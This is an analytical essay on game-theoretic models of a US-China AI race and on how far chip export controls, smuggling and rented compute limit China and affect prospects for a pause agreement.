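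Researchers disagree about which game the two countries are playing, largely because they assume different aims. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each state values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that slows down for safety loses ground at once. The result is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman assume that states put survival first and arrive at a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. A description of the danger rarely settles which game applies. In *GT-HARMBENCH* (2026), Cobben, Huang and colleagues had a language model match 604 AI risks involving several parties to standard games, and the average risk fitted three of them.

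Leaders' statements about their own preferences are mixed. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" fits the prisoner's dilemma. But *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He said "I think so," and Dario Amodei agreed. Those preferences fit a stag hunt, though such statements commit them to nothing and both men lead companies rather than countries.

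### The first model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of the AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

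In the model, a working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 the rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team cuts safety until the extra chance of winning no longer makes up for the extra risk. Greater enmity raises the danger, and adding more teams usually does too. A higher maximum capability lowers the danger, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

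Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the paper's formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if neither team knows either capability, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if both teams know both.

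Making capabilities public lowers the chance of disaster when the teams dislike each other less and skill matters little. With enmity and maximum capability both at 0.5, the chance is 67 percent when all capabilities are public and 78 percent when each team knows only its own.

The teams in the model cannot agree to stop, and they learn only how strong everyone is. An inspector reports whether a rival is keeping a promise, so the finding is not a case against inspectors. It is still a warning about inspections that reveal too much, because a country that learned its rival was only weeks behind might be tempted to resume the race.

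### When the leader would pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe must be before a state prefers to pause. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, but anyone can check the algebra. The model has one leader and one follower, and uses the symbols below.

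| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | Chance that a system built in a race stays under control; a pause makes it 1 |
| W | Winner's advantage, from 0 to 1; a safe winner gets 1 and a safe loser gets 1 − W |
| C | Cost of losing control, to both sides, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 |
| P | Leader's chance of winning if both sides make the same choice; P_lose is 1 − P |
| σ | Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence |
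| B | Advantage gained by racing against a rival that has paused, equal to (1 − s)/σ |

Suppose the follower pauses. If the leader pauses too, it wins with probability P. If it races instead, its chance of winning rises to P_race = P/[P + (1 − P)e^(−B)]. Winning instead of losing is worth W, so racing brings an expected gain of W × (P_race − P).

But a racing leader that wins loses control of its system with probability 1 − s. It then forgoes the prize of 1 and suffers the cost C. The leader should therefore pause if

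P_race × (1 − s) × (1 + C) ≥ W × (P_race − P).

Dividing both sides by P_race × (1 − s) and substituting the formula for P_race gives

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P_lose − 1.

Suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1), σ is 0.1, and the leader has a 40 percent chance of losing. If racing is 80 percent safe, B is 2 and the threshold for C is 5 × 0.8647 × 0.4 − 1, or about 0.73. If racing is 95 percent safe, B is 0.5 and the threshold is 20 × 0.3935 × 0.4 − 1, or about 2.15. A leader that sees a one-in-five risk of catastrophe should therefore pause even if the catastrophe would be only about three-quarters as bad as a safe win would be good. If the risk is one in twenty, the leader should pause only if the catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as the win would be good.

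These thresholds are low for anyone who thinks human extinction is a possible result. They apply only if the follower pauses, however. Against a follower that races, the leader's condition becomes

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P_lose − 1.

At the paper's usual value of s, 0.85, the leader joins a pause once C reaches 1.07 but pauses alone only once C reaches 6.89. Between those values it does whatever it expects the follower to do, as in the stag hunt.

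The model's assumptions also favor a pause, because one side still wins the prize safely in the end even if both pause. That fits a short delay for safety work better than a decades-long ban, which would postpone the benefits and so require a higher C. The thresholds fall, making a pause easier, if losing is less bad (a smaller W) or if neither side is sure that racing would work (a larger σ).

### What a larger lead does

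The follower's conditions are the same as the leader's, except that they use the leader's chance of winning instead of the leader's chance of losing. A larger lead therefore has opposite effects on the two countries' willingness to pause. The table gives the lowest C at which each would pause, calculated from the paper's formulas with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and s = 0.85.

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader pauses if follower does | Follower pauses if leader does | Leader pauses even if follower races |
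|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 60% | 1.07 | 2.11 | 6.89 |
| 75% | 0.29 | 2.88 | 3.93 |
| 90% | Always | 3.66 | 0.97 |

A leader that is 90 percent sure of winning gains little from speed, so it can be careful. Its follower has almost no chance of winning unless it takes less care. If C is 2 in the bottom row, the leader pauses and the follower keeps racing, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". If C is 2 at parity, both sides would keep a joint pause, though both would also race if each expected the other to.

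This supports half of Amodei's strategy. A long lead makes it easier for the United States to slow down, but it gives China less reason to join in. The leader could change that by making defeat less harmful to the follower. If it could credibly promise to share enough of the benefits to reduce W from 1 to 0.5, the follower's threshold in the bottom row would fall from 3.66 to 1.33. The follower might doubt that promise, because a country with a decisive advantage could break it.

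### Why compute growth puts a clock on a pause

Countries can join a pause and cheat later, whereas in that model they choose only once. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how long a pause like the one in Plan A could last before one side found cheating worthwhile.

In Gan's example, the leader is six months ahead when both countries stop developing more capable AI. If the follower continued while the leader stopped, it would need 12 months to catch up, because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's advances, and there is less to absorb as the gap closes. The leader would have those 12 months to discover the breach and respond.

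That time shrinks during the pause, even though neither country trains a better model, because both keep adding chips. In the example, compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. A follower that started cheating after one year would catch up in 8.6 months. If it started after two years, it would have the same gap to close but do research four times as fast as at the start of the pause, and would catch up in 5.7 months. Inspectors who took ten months to notice cheating would therefore catch it in time at the start of the pause but not a year later.

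Gan then calculates how much monitoring would deter a breakout. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond, but only 1.0 if it is caught in time, because the rival resumes development. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of escaping detection is above 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent, so monitoring that catches 32 percent of breakouts in time is enough to deter them.

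Suppose monitoring would uncover a breakout at an average rate of m times a month, and the rival has w months to respond. The chance that the breakout goes undetected throughout that time is e^(−mw). Adequate monitoring must lower this chance to 68 percent, so m × w must be at least 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Since cooperating raises a country's payoff by 1.5, it will accept an m of at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. At that rate, w must be at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, adequate monitoring would lower a country's payoff by more than cooperating raises it.

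| Change to the example | Months needed to respond | Agreement can hold until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 5.44 | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | Month 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the agreement more valuable. It cuts the assumed risk of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, which raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and both countries will pay for more monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring simply lets them buy twice as much of it. A country that began cheating after month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause could not catch up before the planned restart, so the agreement does not fail at that point.

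The dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. The finding that the time to respond shrinks is more robust, since it assumes only that compute grows. With compute doubling every three months, the agreement would hold only until month 10.9. A cap on chip production, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty allows, would delay that point by slowing the growth of compute.

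Deterrence is also a weak standard. If monitoring were just intensive enough to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would require monitoring more than three times as intensive as either country would pay for. Monitoring that only just deters cheating would do little to reassure a government that feared its rival was irrational or desperate enough to take the risk.

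### How danger and closeness change the clock

In Gan's model, a more dangerous race can weaken an agreement, because deterrence depends on the leader's threat to resume racing. Along the model's main path, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A leader that took this figure seriously would rather stay paused and fall behind than resume racing, and the follower would know it. Safety research during the pause makes racing less deadly and the threat believable again after 6.1 months, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. If an unrestrained race is much safer, with a 25 percent risk for a leader developing at full speed, the gain from cooperation justifies adequate monitoring only for the first few days.

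The reward for cheating is also uncertain. A follower that broke the pause on its first day would overtake the leader while the leader was paused. But after restarting on schedule, the leader would still be the first to build AI that outperforms top experts in every field. Cheating would therefore benefit the follower only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, for instance in a cyberattack.

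Both sides gain much more from a joint pause if the first country to finish can then end the danger from the other's programme. In that case, a 24-month pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent. Otherwise, it cuts the risk only from 99 to 79 percent.

Close rivals have less time to respond. A follower still six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for the agreement to start unless monitoring became cheaper. A lead gives inspectors more time but also makes the follower more reluctant to cooperate, much as it does in the model by Roussel and colleagues. If the leader expects 60 percent of the control after a race instead of half, the agreement lasts only until month 2.9, because the follower has less to gain from cooperating.

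### Restraint without a treaty

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask whether rivals might hold back without a treaty. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop, from zero to full speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

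The outcome depends on how high the risk is. If it is low, only racing is stable, because either firm does better by racing forever than by keeping pace with safety research. If it is high, constant racing by both firms is unstable, because the leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not. In between, both racing and restraint are stable, and which one happens depends on expectations.

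In one example from that middle range, a firm with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing against a rival that never slows. If it first slows to the pace of safety research and races again once its rival has caught up, it gets 0.3396. Slowing down while its rival races lowers its payoff by only 1.5 percent, but that is enough to make it race.

Firms are more likely to show restraint when safety research is faster and when they are more patient. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain when the risk is moderate. A firm that can hide a new model until it deploys it can build up a lead before its rival reacts, and the longer the delay, the more the firm gains by cheating. If the risk is high enough, restraint can survive any delay.

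This looks like the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found, but the teams in their model could not respond to one another. Information helps rivals show restraint when they can respond to a broken promise, but it is dangerous when they can use it only to decide how much safety to sacrifice.

Trust matters separately from information. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that each suspect the other will never stop. If the suspicion is strong, both race until disaster strikes, even if both would actually be willing to stop. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can at first make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. This problem disappears once detection is fast enough.

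Fudenberg and Koh model firms in both papers and say only that the results may apply to the United States and China. They may not, because the firms in the models care only about profit. A state would also care about deaths, which should make it more cautious, but it might fear conquest more than a firm fears losing market share.

### Voters, companies and mistaken beliefs

All these models treat each side as a single decision-maker, but real governments answer to people with other concerns. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American party facing an election every four years may put its short-term interests ahead of the country's long-term interests. Since impatience makes racing more attractive, a president who expects to leave office before the benefits of a pause arrive could rationally break an agreement that the country as a whole would gain by keeping.

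Washington could want to comply with a treaty while an American company cheated. Neither model covers this case, because Gan does not work out what governments' AI developers would do, and Fudenberg and Koh model firms without governments. A company might even break the rules without knowing it, as OpenAI's trouble with its own agents suggests, and a foreign inspector might then report it as a breakout. Gan's model assumes that every report of cheating is true, so it cannot show how often false alarms would restart a race.

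Mistaken beliefs about risk may matter most. Suppose a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win is good, and the government in front has a 60 percent chance of winning. By the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, both governments would keep a joint pause if they thought racing carried a 20 percent risk of losing control. If both thought the risk was 1 percent, neither would, whatever the true risk. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, allows for different beliefs about costs and timing, but what leaders actually believe can't be worked out from any model.

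Roussel and colleagues think those beliefs are moving towards caution. They cite open letters by scientists, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the founding of AI safety institutes. But Trump has since revoked Biden's order, and most of this evidence comes from the West, so it reveals little about what Xi Jinping believes. If the two governments studied the risk together and reached a similar estimate, each would at least know whether the other had a reason to keep its word.

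## How far the chip controls hold China back

The size of the American lead affects whether either rival would keep an agreement, and the chip controls are meant to enlarge that lead. There is good evidence that the controls have left China with fewer and weaker AI chips. China's total computing power is harder to count, because its companies smuggle in some chips and rent some computing power abroad. The effect on Chinese AI models is the hardest to establish, since the best of them seem only months behind American ones.

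### What China can make

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's expected 5.9 million chips would equal 23 million H100s, because most of them are far more powerful than the H100. Huawei's best chip this year, the Ascend 950, does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as the H100.

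The controls on chipmaking tools account for part of this gap. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes a growing share of Huawei's chips but cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. It has to print fine circuits in several passes with older equipment, which is slower and costs more. It still fits only about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese replacements for ASML's machines will be ready before 2030.

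For now, high-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before BIS restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use it up this year. It estimates the sources of memory for Huawei's 2026 chips as follows.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower kind, probably Chinese |
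| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese firms could supply, it would reach only 11 percent. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

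Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. A system due at the end of 2026 links 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Distant chips in so large a system may exchange data slowly, so much depends on software, where Huawei is weak. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. There have since been signs of progress. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. But in September Inc. Russia reported that leading Chinese developers still trained on Nvidia chips and used Chinese ones mainly to run finished models.

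Market share is a poor measure of how well China is coping with the chip controls, since a Chinese firm can take most of a market because its chips are good or because its customers cannot get anything else. Huawei has no trouble finding buyers, and expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that this is Huawei's own unverified estimate. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese firms to have 86 percent of the home market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025, according to Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*.

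### Smuggled and rented compute

*Diversion and resale* (2026) explains how Epoch AI combined two calculations to reach its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing in 2024 and 2025. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases brings the total to 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the amount each sells, which gives 700,000. The similarity of the two results is only partly reassuring, because both calculations use some of the same cases. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts at about a quarter.

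The trade in smuggled chips grew from an estimated 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so even controls that smugglers evade reduce the number of chips Chinese companies can buy with the same money.

Renting chips abroad is cheaper than smuggling them in and, until November 2026, was usually legal. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, where customers often reserve computing power for five to seven years. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a chip that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Those chips have the computing power of about 34,000 H100s, which is 45 times the limit in the new BIS rule.

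Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent in total. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is roughly what remains of the 20 million sold since 2022 after she subtracts sales to China, to companies that do not rent out chips, and to American frontier developers. The lower figure comes from press reports of deals, and she thinks the true number is probably close to it. Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated about 1 million. Even King's lower figure would add a third to the roughly two million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's estimates imply are inside China.

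That total is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million, based on what Chinese AI companies would need for the work they do. A ChinaTalk colleague independently counted supply and reached almost the same figure, though both could be wrong. The 2.8 million estimate differs from Epoch AI's by less than the uncertainty about smuggling alone.

All these estimates put China far behind. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which is 7 percent of the computing power of the largest American one. *A big lesson of my China visit*, an Understanding AI article based on a visit to Chinese AI companies, concluded that compute shortages were holding them back. The controls have left China short of compute but still able to train large models. On paper, the chips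 at Horinger could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks.

### Megaspeed and the limits of enforcement

The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to track chips after a legal sale. The Singapore company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reporting cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 may not all have gone to China. Megaspeed says the recent allegations lack verifiable evidence, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia's China loophole?*.

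The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025, according to a government statement quoted by ETV Bharat. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry. Singapore has looked into possible false export declarations, and Malaysia is investigating whether chips left the country.

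BIS relies on chip sellers to vet their customers, but a seller's management may have commercial or personal reasons to look less closely.

BIS has few other options. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes it as having a relatively small budget and outdated technology. Nvidia and the server makers are generally not liable for what happens to chips after a reseller takes them over, unless they knew that the reseller planned to divert them. Inspections can also fail. According to a 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Supermicro, the defendants filled a site with dummy servers carrying real-looking serial numbers to hide that the working ones had gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

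### The gap between models

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. This is only a proxy for the gap between China and the United States, though people often treat it as the gap itself because many of the strongest open models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American. American companies also publish open models, and if one of those is the best, China is further behind than the estimate implies. Some Chinese developers keep their strongest models closed, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate also leaves out models that American companies use internally but have not released.

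In a more direct comparison in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. The comparison covers only two models and one kind of ability, but both governments care about that ability, and the result is close to Epoch AI's.

China has a small share of the world's compute, yet its models are only months behind American ones, because training one good model takes a small part of a country's chips. The rest go to experiments and to serving customers, so a shortage limits how many people can use a model before it limits how good the model is. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year while the United States kept its large advantage in total compute.

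A follower also needs less compute than the leader did. A developer who reaches a given level of ability four months late needs about 30 percent less compute at the slowest rate of improvement in training methods that Barnett cites, and about 75 percent less at the fastest. A follower may save more compute by distilling the leader's model. A short gap therefore does not prove that the controls have failed, because China might have drawn level or gone ahead with more chips. But the controls have not produced the gap of years that some supporters hoped for.

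It is also unclear which chips the Chinese models were trained on. The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) reports an unverified claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, that traces in the published weights show four Chinese developers used Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Even if true, the claim would not establish smuggling, because those companies could have legally rented Blackwell chips abroad.

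### Did the controls make China's AI more open?

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) suggest that the controls encouraged Chinese developers to build on open models, which no foreign company can cut off. Their main evidence comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted how often people copied, or "forked", software projects in the weeks around four American measures: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

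Around these events, Chinese copying of language-model projects rose by 0.143 forks per project per week, while American copying rose by 0.012. Jin and colleagues also compared language-model projects with other software, to rule out a general rise in Chinese activity on the site.

The study infers developers' locations from the time of each fork, counting it as Chinese if it happened at or before hour 17 and as American if it happened later. If the times are in universal time, as they normally are in GitHub's public records, the Chinese group also includes forks made during most of the European working day and the morning in New York. Other events could also explain the rise. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after that month's controls, and Chinese programmers would have wanted to try it regardless of what BIS did.

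Jin and colleagues also found that after October 2022 China gained on the United States in the number of papers about making AI run on less compute. But they compare numbers of papers rather than shares, so rapid growth in all Chinese AI research would produce the same result. And China was promoting open-source software well before the controls.

The evidence supports only the association claimed, but it is plausible that chip shortages lead companies to develop efficient methods and publish their models. A company that cannot buy enough chips has good reason to study efficient methods, and one that cannot serve many customers itself gives up less by publishing its model.

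### Whether to sell the H200

Supporters of selling Nvidia's H200 to China say the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Programmers who write for Nvidia's chips get used to its software, and switching to Huawei's takes time and money. Each sale also deprives Huawei of revenue and a customer who would report faults. Epoch AI gives this argument some support, since it expects Chinese developers forced to use Huawei's Ascend chips to help improve them.

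Opponents reply that the sales would give China the thing it lacks most, computing power. McGuire calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that 3 million H200s would provide more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. They would also more than double what China has now. King writes that BIS reportedly limits each customer to 75,000 chips, so actual sales would probably be much smaller.

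So far there have been few sales to test either argument. On 20 November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for H200s as the Chinese tried to build their own chips, The Straits Times reports. He thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind". He has a political interest in saying the administration's policy has done no harm, but his account fits Beijing's pressure on companies to avoid American chips.

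If he is right, the H200 has created little new dependence and done little to strengthen a rival. If demand is low because Beijing is blocking orders, a more generous American policy would change nothing. If it is low because companies were renting better chips abroad, the new BIS rule should bring H200 orders back in 2027.

Sales of the H20 were an earlier test of the dependence argument. China imported almost $18 billion worth of these chips before the ban of April 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Beijing kept funding its domestic chip industry throughout. The sales evidently did not lead Beijing to abandon that effort, though they may have slowed Huawei by taking some of its customers. The dependence argument is therefore stronger for companies, which want the best chip they can get, than for the Chinese state, which sees dependence as the problem.

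### Why the same evidence supports opposite verdicts

A Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. McGuire thinks that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Huawei's growing output lends the executive some support. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei produced 200,000 of its main AI chips in 2024. Huawei is expected to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, but they are worth less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output.

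How much the controls have held China back depends on how much computing power it would have built without them, which can't be observed. Suppose China has two million H100-equivalents. If its companies would otherwise have bought four million more, the controls have cut its compute by two-thirds, but if they could have afforded only one million more, the cut is a third. Money may well have been a limit, because Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But a company short of chips also has trouble serving paying customers, so the controls may have caused some of that low revenue.

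It is just as hard to tell how much of Beijing's response was caused by the controls and how much would have happened anyway. Beijing had made technological self-reliance a national priority by 2016, six years before the first broad controls. Anyone who thinks self-sufficiency was coming regardless will conclude that the controls are keeping a rival short of chips in the meantime, while anyone who thinks Chinese companies would have gone on buying from Nvidia will conclude that Washington helped to create a rival.

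The verdict on the controls also depends on whether the aim is to delay China or to deny it frontier AI altogether. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the withholding of AI models, but its reasoning also applies to chips. A restriction delays only those who have no other way to get something equivalent. If there are several independent ways, each with a constant rate of success, the rates add up. Suppose a Chinese developer would wait an average of 12 months to get a large cluster by renting, 24 by smuggling and 48 by buying from Huawei. Using whichever came first, it would wait an average of 1/(1/12 + 1/24 + 1/48), or about 7 months. Closing off renting would raise that to 16 months.

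These waiting times are invented, but they show why the controls can impose a real delay on China without stopping it. American rules can make it harder to rent or smuggle chips, but China largely controls Huawei's production. Nine extra months would be worth a lot to Amodei, who wants time for safety work, but would not be enough for someone who wants to keep China from ever building a dangerous system.

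The next year should provide better evidence of the controls' effect than the last four, because Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory is running out and foreign data centres will need licences from February to keep serving their large Chinese clients. If Chinese models are still only four to seven months behind at the end of 2027, even though China has lost much of that memory and computing capacity, total compute matters less to model quality than supporters of the controls believe.

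## Do chip controls help or hinder an agreement?

The controls have left China short of compute, but it is disputed whether the shortage brings a deal on frontier AI any closer. Supporters of the controls think they give Washington leverage:

1. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and the controls restrict who gets them, so inspectors could count a country's compute and check a limit on it.
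2. The controls widen the American lead, and a country that is well ahead can afford to slow down.
3. China wants the chips it cannot buy, so Washington can offer to relax the controls in return for limits on AI.

Critics think the controls breed distrust:

1. Beijing sees them as an attempt to contain China and assumes that American safety proposals have the same purpose.
2. They push China to build its own chip supply chain, which outsiders cannot track.
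3. Chips are also a trade dispute, so a quarrel over them can stop talks on AI safety.

### Do the controls make compute countable?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives three reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large training runs need a lot of power and physical infrastructure, governments can deny people chips, and regulators can measure computation in FLOP. Only the second reason has much to do with export controls. The paper also points out that the controls depend on governments being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion through third countries, but do not provide either ability.

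Chips can be counted mainly because so few firms make them. The controls add some useful records, since the November 2026 rule makes foreign data centres identify their customers. But the controls also give people a reason to hide chips. Nvidia's open sales in Beijing leave invoices and customs entries, while smuggled chips leave false paperwork or none, which is why Epoch AI's estimates of smuggled compute cover such a wide range. Without the controls, China would have more chips, but inspectors would have a better idea of where they were.

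### Does a lead bring restraint?

Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* attributes the democracies' lead in compute to their innovation and to the export controls that protect it. In formal models, a larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause but gives the follower less reason to join the pause.

President Trump has drawn the opposite conclusion about what the leader should do. On 26 September he put the American lead at one to two years, well above what outside tests suggest, and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A later president might use the same lead differently. A lead makes restraint easier, but it cannot make a government want restraint, and a government that does not want it also has the lead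 to protect.

### How much does Beijing want relief?

In September 2025 China was asking the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to Transformer's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda*. China has shown much less interest in finished chips. When Washington let H20 sales resume that summer, China's commerce ministry denied having asked for this. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026) reports that by mid-May 2026 none of the ten Chinese companies approved to buy the H200 had received one. Beijing later let a few companies buy limited numbers of the chip. The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

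This reluctance may be partly a bargaining position. Transformer suggested this in 2025, when Chinese companies announced a series of new chips just before a call between Trump and Xi. If China turns down the H20 and H200, Washington might offer better chips.

The offers most likely to tempt Beijing are memory, chipmaking machines and Nvidia's newest chips. Memory and machines would help China make its own chips, so Washington would be giving up future leverage to get an agreement now. China has little reason to make concessions for the newest chips, because it expects to get them anyway. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump told Fox News in November that he might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation in two or three years, once it was no longer the most advanced.

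### Has either government proposed the trade?

Neither the United States nor China has publicly proposed a specific trade of looser chip controls for AI safety commitments. China came closest in Geneva in May 2024, when, according to former Biden administration officials, its negotiators tied progress on AI safety to the United States rolling back its controls. The United States did not agree, and it tightened the controls again that December.

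In September 2026 the United States and China left chip controls out of their AI talks. Greer, the US trade representative, said the Americans had also taken controls that were national security issues "off the table" in that week's trade talks, and China's list of results from the summit did not mention export controls. Kyle Chan of Brookings found this "especially strange", because Xi had regularly raised them with Biden. He thinks Beijing has become more confident that it can make its own chips. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told The Korea Times that neither side will acknowledge progress on these issues, because anything like a concession would cause trouble at home. The two sides could therefore be doing some bargaining in private.

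Washington has eased its export controls in exchange for concessions unrelated to AI safety. At Busan in 2025 it suspended its extended blacklist in return for a pause in China's new rare-earth controls, according to Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025). For the H200 it asked for a quarter of the sales revenue and set conditions on buyers, but it asked the Chinese government for nothing on AI safety. These deals show that the controls are negotiable, at least at the margins. But Washington has more reason to trade them for rare earths than for a Chinese promise about AI, because a rare-earth shortage would hurt American factories within months, while the president considers the danger from AI manageable.

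### The summons of Nvidia

KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Dario Amodei's plan to pace AI, published in September 2026, a "Cold War playbook". That reading had some basis, since the plan would keep the chip controls in place. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the school of thought behind most proposals to cap training runs. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether a cap would be a second way of enforcing the controls.

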